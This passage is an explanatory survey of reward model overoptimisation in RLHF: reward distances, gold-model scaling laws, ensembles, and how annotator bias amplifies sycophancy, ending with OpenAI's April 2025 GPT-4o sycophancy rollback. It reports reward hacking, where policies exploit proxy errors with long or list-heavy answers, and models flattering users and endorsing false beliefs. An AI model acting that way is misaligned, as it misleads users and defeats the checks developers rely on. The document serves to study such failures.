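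In 2021 Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* to remove the differences that don't matter. For tasks with several steps, these include "shaping" terms, which move reward from one step to another without changing which policy is best. EPIC works as follows:

1. Choose a distribution of situations and actions to compare the rewards on.
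2. Remove shaping from each reward by subtracting averages over that distribution. For single outputs to a prompt, this means subtracting the prompt's average score.
3. Compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying all the scores by 10 has no effect.
4. Convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

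In the example, the adjusted reference scores are 1, 0 and −1. The model with scores of 30, 20 and 10 has a correlation of 1 with them and a distance of 0. The other model's adjusted scores are 0.4, 0.6 and −1, with a correlation of 0.80 and a distance of 0.31.

EPIC comes with a guarantee about regret, which is the true reward lost by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the reference. The regret is at most

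16 × K × (size of the reference reward) × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

γ is the discount on future rewards, and the size is the root mean square of the reference reward. K is the largest factor by which either of the two best policies visits a situation more often than that situation occurs in the comparison distribution. If the optimised policy always writes one output that makes up a thousandth of the comparison set, K is at least 1,000, and the guarantee is nearly useless.

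STARC (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) is a family of distances with a stronger guarantee. The steps are similar, but STARC removes everything from each reward that can't affect the ordering of policies. Doing this requires knowing how the environment responds to actions. STARC then divides each adjusted reward by its size and measures the distance between the results. For a single prompt and straight-line distance, this gives √(2 − 2ρ), or 0.63 in the example.

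STARC's guarantee covers any two policies, not just the best ones. If the learned reward rates one policy at least as highly as another, switching to it loses at most a constant times the STARC distance, where the loss is measured in true reward as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. Conversely, a large distance guarantees that the loss is large for some such pair of policies. According to Skalse and colleagues, EPIC has neither property. Its bound depends on the size of the raw reward, which shaping can inflate without changing the gap between the best and worst policies.

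For the three outputs, the STARC distance limits the regret to 1.26 points. The actual regret is 1 point, because the policy writes the output worth 2 instead of the one worth 3. The limit is much looser with more outputs, because the constant can grow with the square root of their number. With 10,000 outputs, the constant is about 71, so the guarantee is informative only if the distance is below 0.014, which requires a correlation of about 0.9999.

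A language model has far more than 10,000 possible outputs, too many to compute the distance between two reward functions over all of them. Wen and colleagues also point out that these methods assume access to the true reward, which RLHF is designed to do without. If a larger reward model is used in place of the true reward, a small distance shows only that the two models agree, and they may share mistakes.

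### Low average error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved in 2024 that rare outputs are a problem for any check based on average error. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* measures the average difference between the learned and true rewards on the training distribution, as a share of the true reward's range. If this error is small enough, a policy trained on the reward model must have low regret. But for any fixed level of error above zero, there are training distributions on which a reward model can have an error that low and still lead to a policy with high regret. This can happen whenever some bad policy produces only outputs that are rare in the data, because a reward model can score those outputs completely wrongly while barely raising its average error.

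Suppose a policy writes three kinds of output, and the reward model is exactly right about two of them.

| Kind | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | 0.1% | 0 | 1.5 |

If a reward model overrates a bad 0.1% of outputs by 1.5 and scores the rest correctly, its average error is 0.0015 and it misorders only 0.2% of random pairs. A test set of 500 random outputs has a 61% chance of containing no bad outputs. But the policy that maximises the learned reward produces only bad outputs, so its true reward is 0, compared with 0.55 for the starting policy.

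Fluri and colleagues show that a KL penalty doesn't remove the problem in general. With a penalty weight β of 0.05, the best policy under the penalty still produces the bad output 99.5% of the time. Raising β to 0.2 cuts this to 7% and lifts the true reward to 0.74, but it also limits the good output to about 54%. The right β depends on how badly the reward model overrates its worst mistake, which the developer doesn't know beforehand.

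In this example, an average error below 0.001 would guarantee that the bad output scores below the good one. The threshold is that low because the bad output makes up a thousandth of the data. Any particular 100-word answer is many orders of magnitude rarer, so a useful guarantee for a language model would need an error too small to measure with any test set.

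## Measuring the gap between proxy and true reward during optimisation

Developers compare a policy's reward score with a second measure that the policy isn't trained on, because the score can rise without the policy improving. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines an output's proxy gap as its true reward minus its learned reward. Researchers usually put the two rewards on a common scale, set the starting policy's average to zero, and compare how far each has risen.

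### The gold-reward experiment

Tracking true reward with human judges is expensive because it requires detecting small changes at many points. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of the judges. (They are a different group from the Gao and colleagues who added errors to preference labels.) This gold reward model was InstructGPT's, with 6 billion parameters. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters generated 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers always labelled the output with the higher gold score as preferred. They held out a tenth of these comparisons and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

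"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" optimised the policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and plotted the proxy and true reward against the KL divergence from the starting policy. The training labels contained no errors, so any gap between the two rewards came from what the proxy failed to learn.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the answers a 12-million-parameter proxy picked.

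| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Gold scores on a single prompt fluctuate during optimisation, but their average over many prompts follows a smooth curve that rises and then falls.

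### Where the curves peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues found that the average gold reward follows

gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

and for reinforcement learning

gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly that gain declines. Both depend on the reward model and its training data, and their values differ between the two methods.

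The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is α²/(4β) at d = α/(2β), and the gain disappears at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is β × exp(α/β − 1) at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, gold reward peaks at 1.0 when the KL divergence is 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take 16 nats, or about 24 million samples per prompt, which is more than anyone would draw. If α is 1 and β is 0.4 for reinforcement learning, gold reward peaks at 1.8 at 20 nats, and the whole gain is lost by 148 nats, which a long run can reach.

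The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted later results less well.

### What changes the curve

Larger reward models had a lower β under both methods, so their gold reward peaked higher. For reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every size.

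More data also raised the gold reward, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that number, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same data didn't help. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Training once on 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, training four times on them gave 0.684, and training once on 8,000 gave 0.655.

The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Contrary to what one might expect, the larger policy did not exploit the proxy faster, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

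Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. The penalty also made the policy stop moving sooner, but a developer could achieve that by ending training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty is mainly useful to developers who can't tell when to stop training.

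### Selection on noise

The simplest cause of a gap is that choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors. Suppose an output's proxy reward is its gold reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0. Among outputs with proxy reward s, the average gold reward is

s × variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, this is s/2, because gold reward and error then contribute to the sum in the same way and each accounts for half of it on average.

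In best-of-16 sampling, if gold reward and error are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the proxy reward has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen output's proxy reward is on average 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.50, above the mean. Half of that, 1.25, is gold reward and the other half is error. A perfect reward model would have gained 1.77, so the noise reduces the actual gain by 29% and makes it look twice as large as it is.

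A reward model this noisy would not look especially bad in testing, because it would order 75% of random pairs correctly, slightly more than InstructGPT's reward models did on human labels.

With this kind of noise, the average gold reward is always half the proxy reward, so it keeps rising with more samples. Gao and colleagues prove a similar result for small errors that aren't normally distributed, and conclude that something else must make the gold reward fall in their curves.

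### Why gold reward falls

One possible cause is a few enormous errors. Suppose a reward model scores 999 outputs in 1,000 perfectly and gives the remaining one a huge bonus unrelated to its quality. The bonuses vary so much in size that the output with the largest bonus always scores highest. The table compares this model with the one above.

| n | Proxy gain, normal errors | Gold gain, normal errors | Gold gain, rare huge errors |
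|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The reward model with rare errors performs better with up to 100 samples. With 10,000, at least one output almost always receives a bonus by error, so the chosen output is no better than a random one.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of this for heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They also show that a KL penalty may not help. Suppose errors exceed t with probability 1/t³. If a policy produces an output with an error of 1,000 one time in 100, the average proxy reward rises by 10 and the KL divergence rises by about 0.16 nats. If it instead produces one with an error of a million one time in 100,000,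 the average proxy reward also rises by 10, but the KL divergence rises by only 0.0003 nats. In both cases nearly all its outputs are unchanged, so the true reward hardly changes. If errors exceeded t with probability exp(−t), raising the average proxy reward by 10 in this way would add about 10 nats, however large the errors were.

If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty provably raises true reward without limit.

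Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The larger, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 outputs from a chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would move 13 nats from its starting point and gain less than 0.03 in reward. So heavy tails probably weren't a problem for these models, though a sample of 16,000 is too small to reveal what happens once in a million outputs. A developer can also rule out infinite rewards by capping the score.

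If the reward model's errors are independent of output quality, best-of-n sampling can't reduce gold reward below its starting value, even when the errors are heavy-tailed. Of two outputs with the same error, the better one is still more likely to be chosen. The policy can end up worse than it started only if the errors favour bad outputs.

Proxy reward can keep rising while true reward falls when optimisation produces outputs unlike the training data. Suppose answers in the training data have up to 300 words, and each 100 words adds a point of true reward. Beyond 300 words, each further 100 takes a point away. Longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model gives a 700-word answer 7 points when the true reward is −1. Gao and colleagues expect that errors of this kind explain most of the fall in true reward in their curves, and they had seen optimised policies write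 very long answers where people would prefer short ones.

### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* (2025) defines reward hacking by two conditions. The proxy must correlate positively with true reward on outputs from the starting policy, and optimising the proxy must produce a policy with lower true reward than the starting policy had. The definition therefore excludes proxies that lacked this correlation from the start.

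The earlier example of a reward model that overrates one output in 1,000 meets the definition. Its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with true reward under the starting policy, but the policy that maximises them produces only bad outputs.

The correlation ρ also limits how bad the result can be. If gains are measured in standard deviations under the starting policy, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ

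Here χ² is the average of (π/π₀)² over the starting policy's outputs, minus 1. The formula comes from splitting the proxy into a part that follows true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. A policy can gain at most √χ² standard deviations from the remainder.

In the example, a policy that writes only the overrated output has a χ² of 999. The formula allows a loss of up to 3.7 standard deviations, and the actual loss is 3.6. A policy that doubles the share of good outputs, from 10% to 20%, has a χ² of 0.11. The formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.24, and the actual gain is 0.33. The first policy's KL divergence is only 6.9 nats, which gives much less warning, and Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising χ² instead of KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues note that, for tasks with several steps, Laidlaw and colleagues also penalise changes in which situations the policy reaches,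 because a penalty on individual actions can be ineffective.

Reward hacking in this sense is more severe than overoptimisation. A policy whose true reward is past its peak but still above the starting policy's is overoptimised, but it doesn't count as reward hacking. In the best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, this is the range between 4 and 16 nats.

### How much optimisation the data can support

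Gao and colleagues could describe the effect of reward model size with a simple formula but found no equally clean one for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a reward model is trained on M comparisons and the policy may move at most K nats, the largest achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

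√(min(log M, K))

In the theoretical model, the true rewards of a large stock of possible outputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each output is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The dataset contains comparisons of M pairs of outputs, chosen without knowing their rewards, and the policy then picks an output for a new prompt.

The limit from K comes from a standard inequality. For any function f, its average under a new policy is at most the KL divergence from the old policy plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old one. Let f be t times the reward above average, for some positive t. For normal rewards this gives

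gain ≤ K/t + t × σ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ × √(2K). For best-of-16 sampling, K is 1.84 nats, so no method with the same K could gain more than 1.92 standard deviations. Best-of-16 sampling with a perfect reward model gains 1.77 standard deviations.

M limits the possible gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The labels give no information about any other output, so its expected reward is the average. At best, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws, for an expected gain of at most σ × √(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

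To show that a policy can get close to these limits, Aouad and colleagues use all M comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) outputs. The policy then picks the best suitable output that K allows from the resulting complete ranking. The highest of √M draws is nearly as good as the highest of M, since log √M is half of log M, so for large M and K the achievable gain is within a factor of √2 of the limit. When labels are noisy, they rank each output by its share of wins, and the errors average out over its many comparisons. Noise changes the constant in front of the law and the amount of data needed before the law applies, but not its form.

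The theory also suggests that the amount of optimisation, K, should grow in step with log(pM), so ten times more data supports 2.3 more nats. The absolute level is harder to set because nobody knows p. With M = 300,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 12.6 if p is 1 and 5.7 if p is 0.001.

### Testing the law with a 70B gold model

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters based on Qwen3. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct to generate 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and grouped these into 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each proxy to choose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they calculated the average gold reward of the chosen responses at each sample size and recorded the highest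 average.

They also repeated the test with noisy labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, 33.6% of which contradicted the gold model's ranking. The table shows how much of the variation in peak gold reward each formula explained under best-of-n sampling.

| Proxy | Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Clean | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
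| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

With clean labels, the √(log M) formula explained 98.9% of the variation for the 1.7B proxy and 97.2% for the 4B proxy. The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. It separates √(log M) from log M much less well, because the two are nearly straight-line functions of each other over this range. √(log M) fitted better for the larger proxies with clean labels, but the two formulas were indistinguishable for the 0.6B proxy. The researchers didn't test the 4B proxy with noisy labels.

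By the theory's estimate, increasing the data 100-fold from 10,000 to a million comparisons raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8, so the largest gain grows by a factor of √(13.8/9.2) ≈ 1.22, or 22%. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 raises it by 29%. Both figures assume that K also grows by 4.6 nats. If K stays fixed below log M, the extra data does not raise the largest gain under this law.

The line fitted in the experiments was a + b√(log M), so the percentage depends on a and b, but the ratio of the gains from successive hundredfold increases in M does not. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by 0.72, and going on to 30 million would raise it by another 0.60. The second increase should therefore produce 83% as much gain as the first, while requiring a hundred times as many additional comparisons.

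The law also suggests why random label noise does limited harm at the peak. If a third of labels were flipped uniformly, a dataset would be worth about a ninth of its size. At 300,000 comparisons, dividing M by nine lowers √(log M) by only 9%. (The noisy labels in the experiment were wrong mostly on close pairs, so this is only a rough guide.)

However, the gains may come partly from more varied prompts, since the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000. The researchers used the gold score to find each peak, which a developer can't do. They also never trained a policy. They tested best-of-n sampling and an idealised version of reinforcement learning that reweights the same 8,192 responses, and the fits were similar. Every output came from the starting policy, so the experiment doesn't cover the new kinds of output that reinforcement learning can produce. The theory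 predicts that gains will level off when K exceeds log M, but not how far they will fall.

### Ensembles of reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and distrust high scores when the models disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five models on the same data, changing only the random seed. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table shows how each method scores two made-up outputs.

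| Output | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 7.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.7 |

One model's error is enough to put B ahead on the mean, but the other two methods choose A.

"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" (2023) used a set-up similar to the 2022 gold-reward experiment, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. Half of the experiments flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models achieved a final gold reward up to about 30% higher than a single model's when labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation. The two more cautious methods, which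 took the lowest score or penalised disagreement between the models, showed no fall in gold reward up to 12,500 samples, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats from the initial policy.

PPO was harder to control. The cautious methods reduced overoptimisation on their own but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to stop it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. This partly qualifies the earlier finding that a KL penalty only acts like early stopping, since here a small penalty worked well with an ensemble. An ensemble of four or five models gave most of the benefit.

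Randomly flipped labels are a favourable test for ensembles, because reward models with different seeds can make different errors when fitting the noise. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences instead. They pretrained five versions of a language model from scratch with different seeds and trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but disagreed more and more about a policy's outputs as the policy was optimised. Disagreement was greatest between models with different pretraining seeds.

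With best-of-n sampling on Reddit posts, summaries chosen by the largest single reward models beat the untrained policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared pretraining and 90% for ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning, separate pretraining also made measured quality much less likely to fall.

But the ensembles didn't stop the policy from exploiting errors that all their members shared. In the preference data for an assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, about 50% of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, while training the policy for factual accuracy instead produced short summaries that left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree about outputs near the line between good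 and bad, but can agree confidently and wrongly about outputs far from the training data.

They also point out that Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix the zero point of the scores, so each model may use a different one for each prompt. Taking the lowest score across models is then meaningless. They fixed this by training the models so that each pair's scores add up to about zero.

Later work has mostly focused on reducing the compute that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that share one network with several output layers, add small trainable adapters to a shared network, or average the parameters of several reward models into one. These versions all share more of the network than separately pretrained models do, so they seem more likely to share errors.

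### What a gold model can't show about people

A gold model replaces the labels people give, so experiments that use one don't measure any difference between those labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on the same feedback would also have rewarded this behaviour, and the experiment would have shown no gap.

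The gold model is also a learned model and makes its own errors. In the riddle about holes and water, it scored the wrong answer, pothole, at 0.55 and the right answer, sponge, at 0.48. At high KL divergence, the policy's outputs may be as unfamiliar to the gold model as to the proxy, so the curve is least reliable at its right-hand end.

These errors probably make the curves look too favourable, because the proxy learned from the gold model and is often built in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence of this when they used two models to judge policies. They detected less reward hacking with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensembles than with PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't seen those data. Neither model is a substitute for human judges, and Aouad and colleagues also leave tests with human preferences to future work.

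### Spending a small budget of human labels

For best-of-n sampling, a developer can estimate the whole curve from one set of ratings, using a 2021 method that Coste and colleagues describe. The developer generates N outputs for a prompt, rates them, and sorts them by proxy reward from lowest to highest. The output in position i has the highest proxy reward in (i−1 choose n−1) of the (N choose n) possible samples of size n, and this share is its rating's weight in the average.

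Suppose people rate four outputs to a prompt 5, 6, 8 and 4 out of 10, in order of rising proxy reward. If we draw some of these outputs at random and keep the one with the highest proxy reward, the expected rating falls as we draw more, from 5.75 with one output to 5.67 with two, 5.0 with three and 4.0 with all four, so more optimisation gives a worse result on this prompt.

With a larger pool, most outputs hardly affect the estimate. If N is 64, the ten with the highest proxy reward carry 96% of the weight for best-of-16 sampling. The developer could have people rate only those ten, plus a few others drawn at random to estimate the starting policy's quality. The money saved is better spent on more prompts.

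Reinforcement learning produces new outputs at each stage, so the developer has to save copies of the policy during training and collect judgements on each. Comparing two copies directly takes fewer judgements than comparing each with the starting policy. Suppose the best copy is 1.0 point better than the starting policy on the Bradley-Terry scale, and a later copy is only 0.6 better. With 200 judgements each, they would beat the starting policy 73% and 65% of the time, a difference of less than two standard errors. If all 400 judgements went to a direct comparison, the best copy would beat the later one 60% of the time, which is four standard errors from 50%.

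If quality rises to a single peak and then falls, a few direct comparisons between copies can locate the peak. If the later of two copies wins, the peak must come after the earlier one; if it loses, the peak must come before the later one. A developer with 1,000 judgements could make three such comparisons of about 330 each, narrowing the range each time. Near the peak, results will be close to 50%, but the choice of copy also matters little there.

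Extrapolating from early judgements is much riskier. Suppose people prefer the policy to its starting version 68% of the time at 4 nats and 75% of the time at 16. Converting these to Bradley-Terry scores and fitting the formula for reinforcement learning puts the peak at 90 nats. If the second figure were 72%, the peak would be at 22 nats. With 200 judgements, a difference of 3 points is about one standard error, so the developer has to keep collecting judgements during training.

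Automatic measurements can help researchers decide when to collect human judgements. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions with a hand-written reward for citations, legal jargon and length. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, but the true reward stayed near zero. Accuracy on new questions fell from 50% to 7%, mostly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. Average length rose from 136 tokens to the limit of 256, which probably cut off many answers. The correlation between proxy and true reward stayed near zero for most of training, so it didn't clearly show when training went wrong. The rise in response length, which can be measured without labels, would have been a good reason to stop and read some outputs.

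## Finding systematic errors in the judgements

Random errors in the judgements weaken the preferences a reward model learns, but if annotators share a bias, training a policy on that reward model optimises for the bias. Even a small bias can change the policy's behaviour a lot, because optimisation under a KL penalty turns a difference in score into an exponential change in probability.

### From a 55% preference to an 86% habit

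Suppose annotators compare pairs of answers in which one agrees with a user's mistaken belief and the other corrects it, and the two are equally good in other respects. If annotators choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20.

For one prompt, training tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. Moving a tiny amount of probability onto an output y changes this objective in proportion to

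r(y) − β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β

At the best policy, this quantity is the same for every output. If it weren't, moving probability from an output with a low value to one with a high value would improve the objective. Solving for π gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Between any two outputs Z cancels, so optimisation multiplies their odds by exp(gap/β). With β at 0.05, a gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 55. A policy that used to agree with 10% of mistaken users had odds of 1 to 9. The new odds are about 6 to 1, so it agrees with 86% of them.

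The table shows how often the optimised policy agrees, for a policy that started at 10%.

| Annotators choose the agreeable answer | Reward gap | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 51% | 0.04 | 12% | 14% | 20% |
| 53% | 0.12 | 17% | 27% | 55% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 46% | 86% | 99.7% |

Random flips do not create a lean toward agreeable answers. If annotators have no lean and 30% of their labels are reversed at random, they still appear to choose the agreeable answer 50% of the time, and the policy's habit stays at 10%. Random flips shrink an existing lean. If annotators choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time, reversing 20% of their labels at random lowers the apparent rate to 53%.

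The 86% figure applies to a policy trained to the optimum, and most training stops earlier. It also assumes that correct answers have no advantage. If annotators valued correctness at 0.3 and agreement at 0.2, agreement would have a net advantage of −0.1, and the policy would agree with only 1.5% of mistaken users. Best-of-n sampling also has a smaller effect. If rewards otherwise follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, choosing the best of 16 outputs raises agreement from 10% to about 14%.

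### When optimisation increases sycophancy

Researchers call the habit of endorsing a user's belief even when it is false sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation increases it. From the exponential formula, they show that the rate of any behaviour changes by

covariance of (behaviour, exp(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is over the starting policy's outputs. For a behaviour that an output either has or lacks, this becomes

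p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the starting rate, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among agreeing outputs, and m₀ is the same average among correcting outputs. In the example above, m₁ is 55.3, m₀ is 1 and Z is 6.4, so the rate rises by 0.09 × 54.3 / 6.4, or 76 percentage points.

The factor p × (1 − p) means that optimisation has little to amplify if the starting policy almost never agrees with mistaken users. With the same lean, a policy that started out agreeing with them 0.1% of the time would end up agreeing 5% of the time. That is a fiftyfold increase, but the policy would still correct most mistaken users.

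Under very weak optimisation, whether agreement increases depends only on whether agreeing outputs score higher on average. Shapira and colleagues trace this average to the annotators' choices between an agreeing output and a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing output. This gap can favour one kind of output even when annotators choose the other more often. Suppose annotators choose agreement 60% of the time on nine pairs in ten, and 2% of the time on the tenth, where the agreeing output endorses something dangerous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average reward gap is −0.02.

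Strong optimisation can reverse the direction again. In that example, a policy trained with β at 0.05 drops the dangerous outputs and almost always writes the other agreeing ones, because exp(r/β) gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring outputs. A developer who looked only at average scores would have expected agreement to fall.

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure") or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They scored the responses with three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the responses generated to support the user had the higher average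 score, and this share was similar for all three reward models.

These reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts. The paper acknowledges that the measured gaps may also come partly from style. An instruction to support the user produces encouraging, confident text, and the researchers did not control for length or tone.

Next, they divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-n sampling to a different policy. As n increased, agreement rose on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others. The same reward model both sorted the prompts and chose the responses, so the test mainly shows that a gap measured on one model's responses carries over to another's. They also found that a policy trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the policy it started from. Both policies came from a separate open-source project, so the comparison does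 not show that the measured gaps caused the increase.

Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising is

λ = β × log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if m₁ is below m₀. In the 55% example λ is 0.05 × log(55.3), or 0.20, which exactly cancels the lean. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, this penalty gives the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum. It leaves the habit at 10% and doesn't remove it.

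They did not test the penalty in training, though they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. In practice the penalty needs a way of knowing that the user is wrong and a detector that recognises agreement, which is another learned proxy. A policy could avoid openly endorsing the user's mistake but still leave it uncorrected, for example by mentioning only the evidence on the user's side.

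Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias toward agreeing with the user is larger when the person who writes the prompt also judges the responses. An independent annotator may know that a user's belief is false, but a user who holds that belief tends to mark a correction as a bad answer. The paper has no data on this, and the most prominent public case has too many other causes to confirm or refute the conjecture.

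### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed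 the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores agreement 0.3 lower than correction, and the user ratings score it 0.4 higher. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, the net gap is −0.16, and with β at 0.05 optimisation cuts the odds of agreeing to about a twenty-fifth. If they make up 50%, the gap is +0.05 and the odds rise 2.7 times. (The numbers are invented, since OpenAI published neither its weights nor a test with the user ratings removed. How much of the change the ratings caused is therefore unknown.)

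OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. That comparison relied on the same kind of judgement as the new reward signal, so a preference for agreement among users would have raised the model's scores on both. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

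### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

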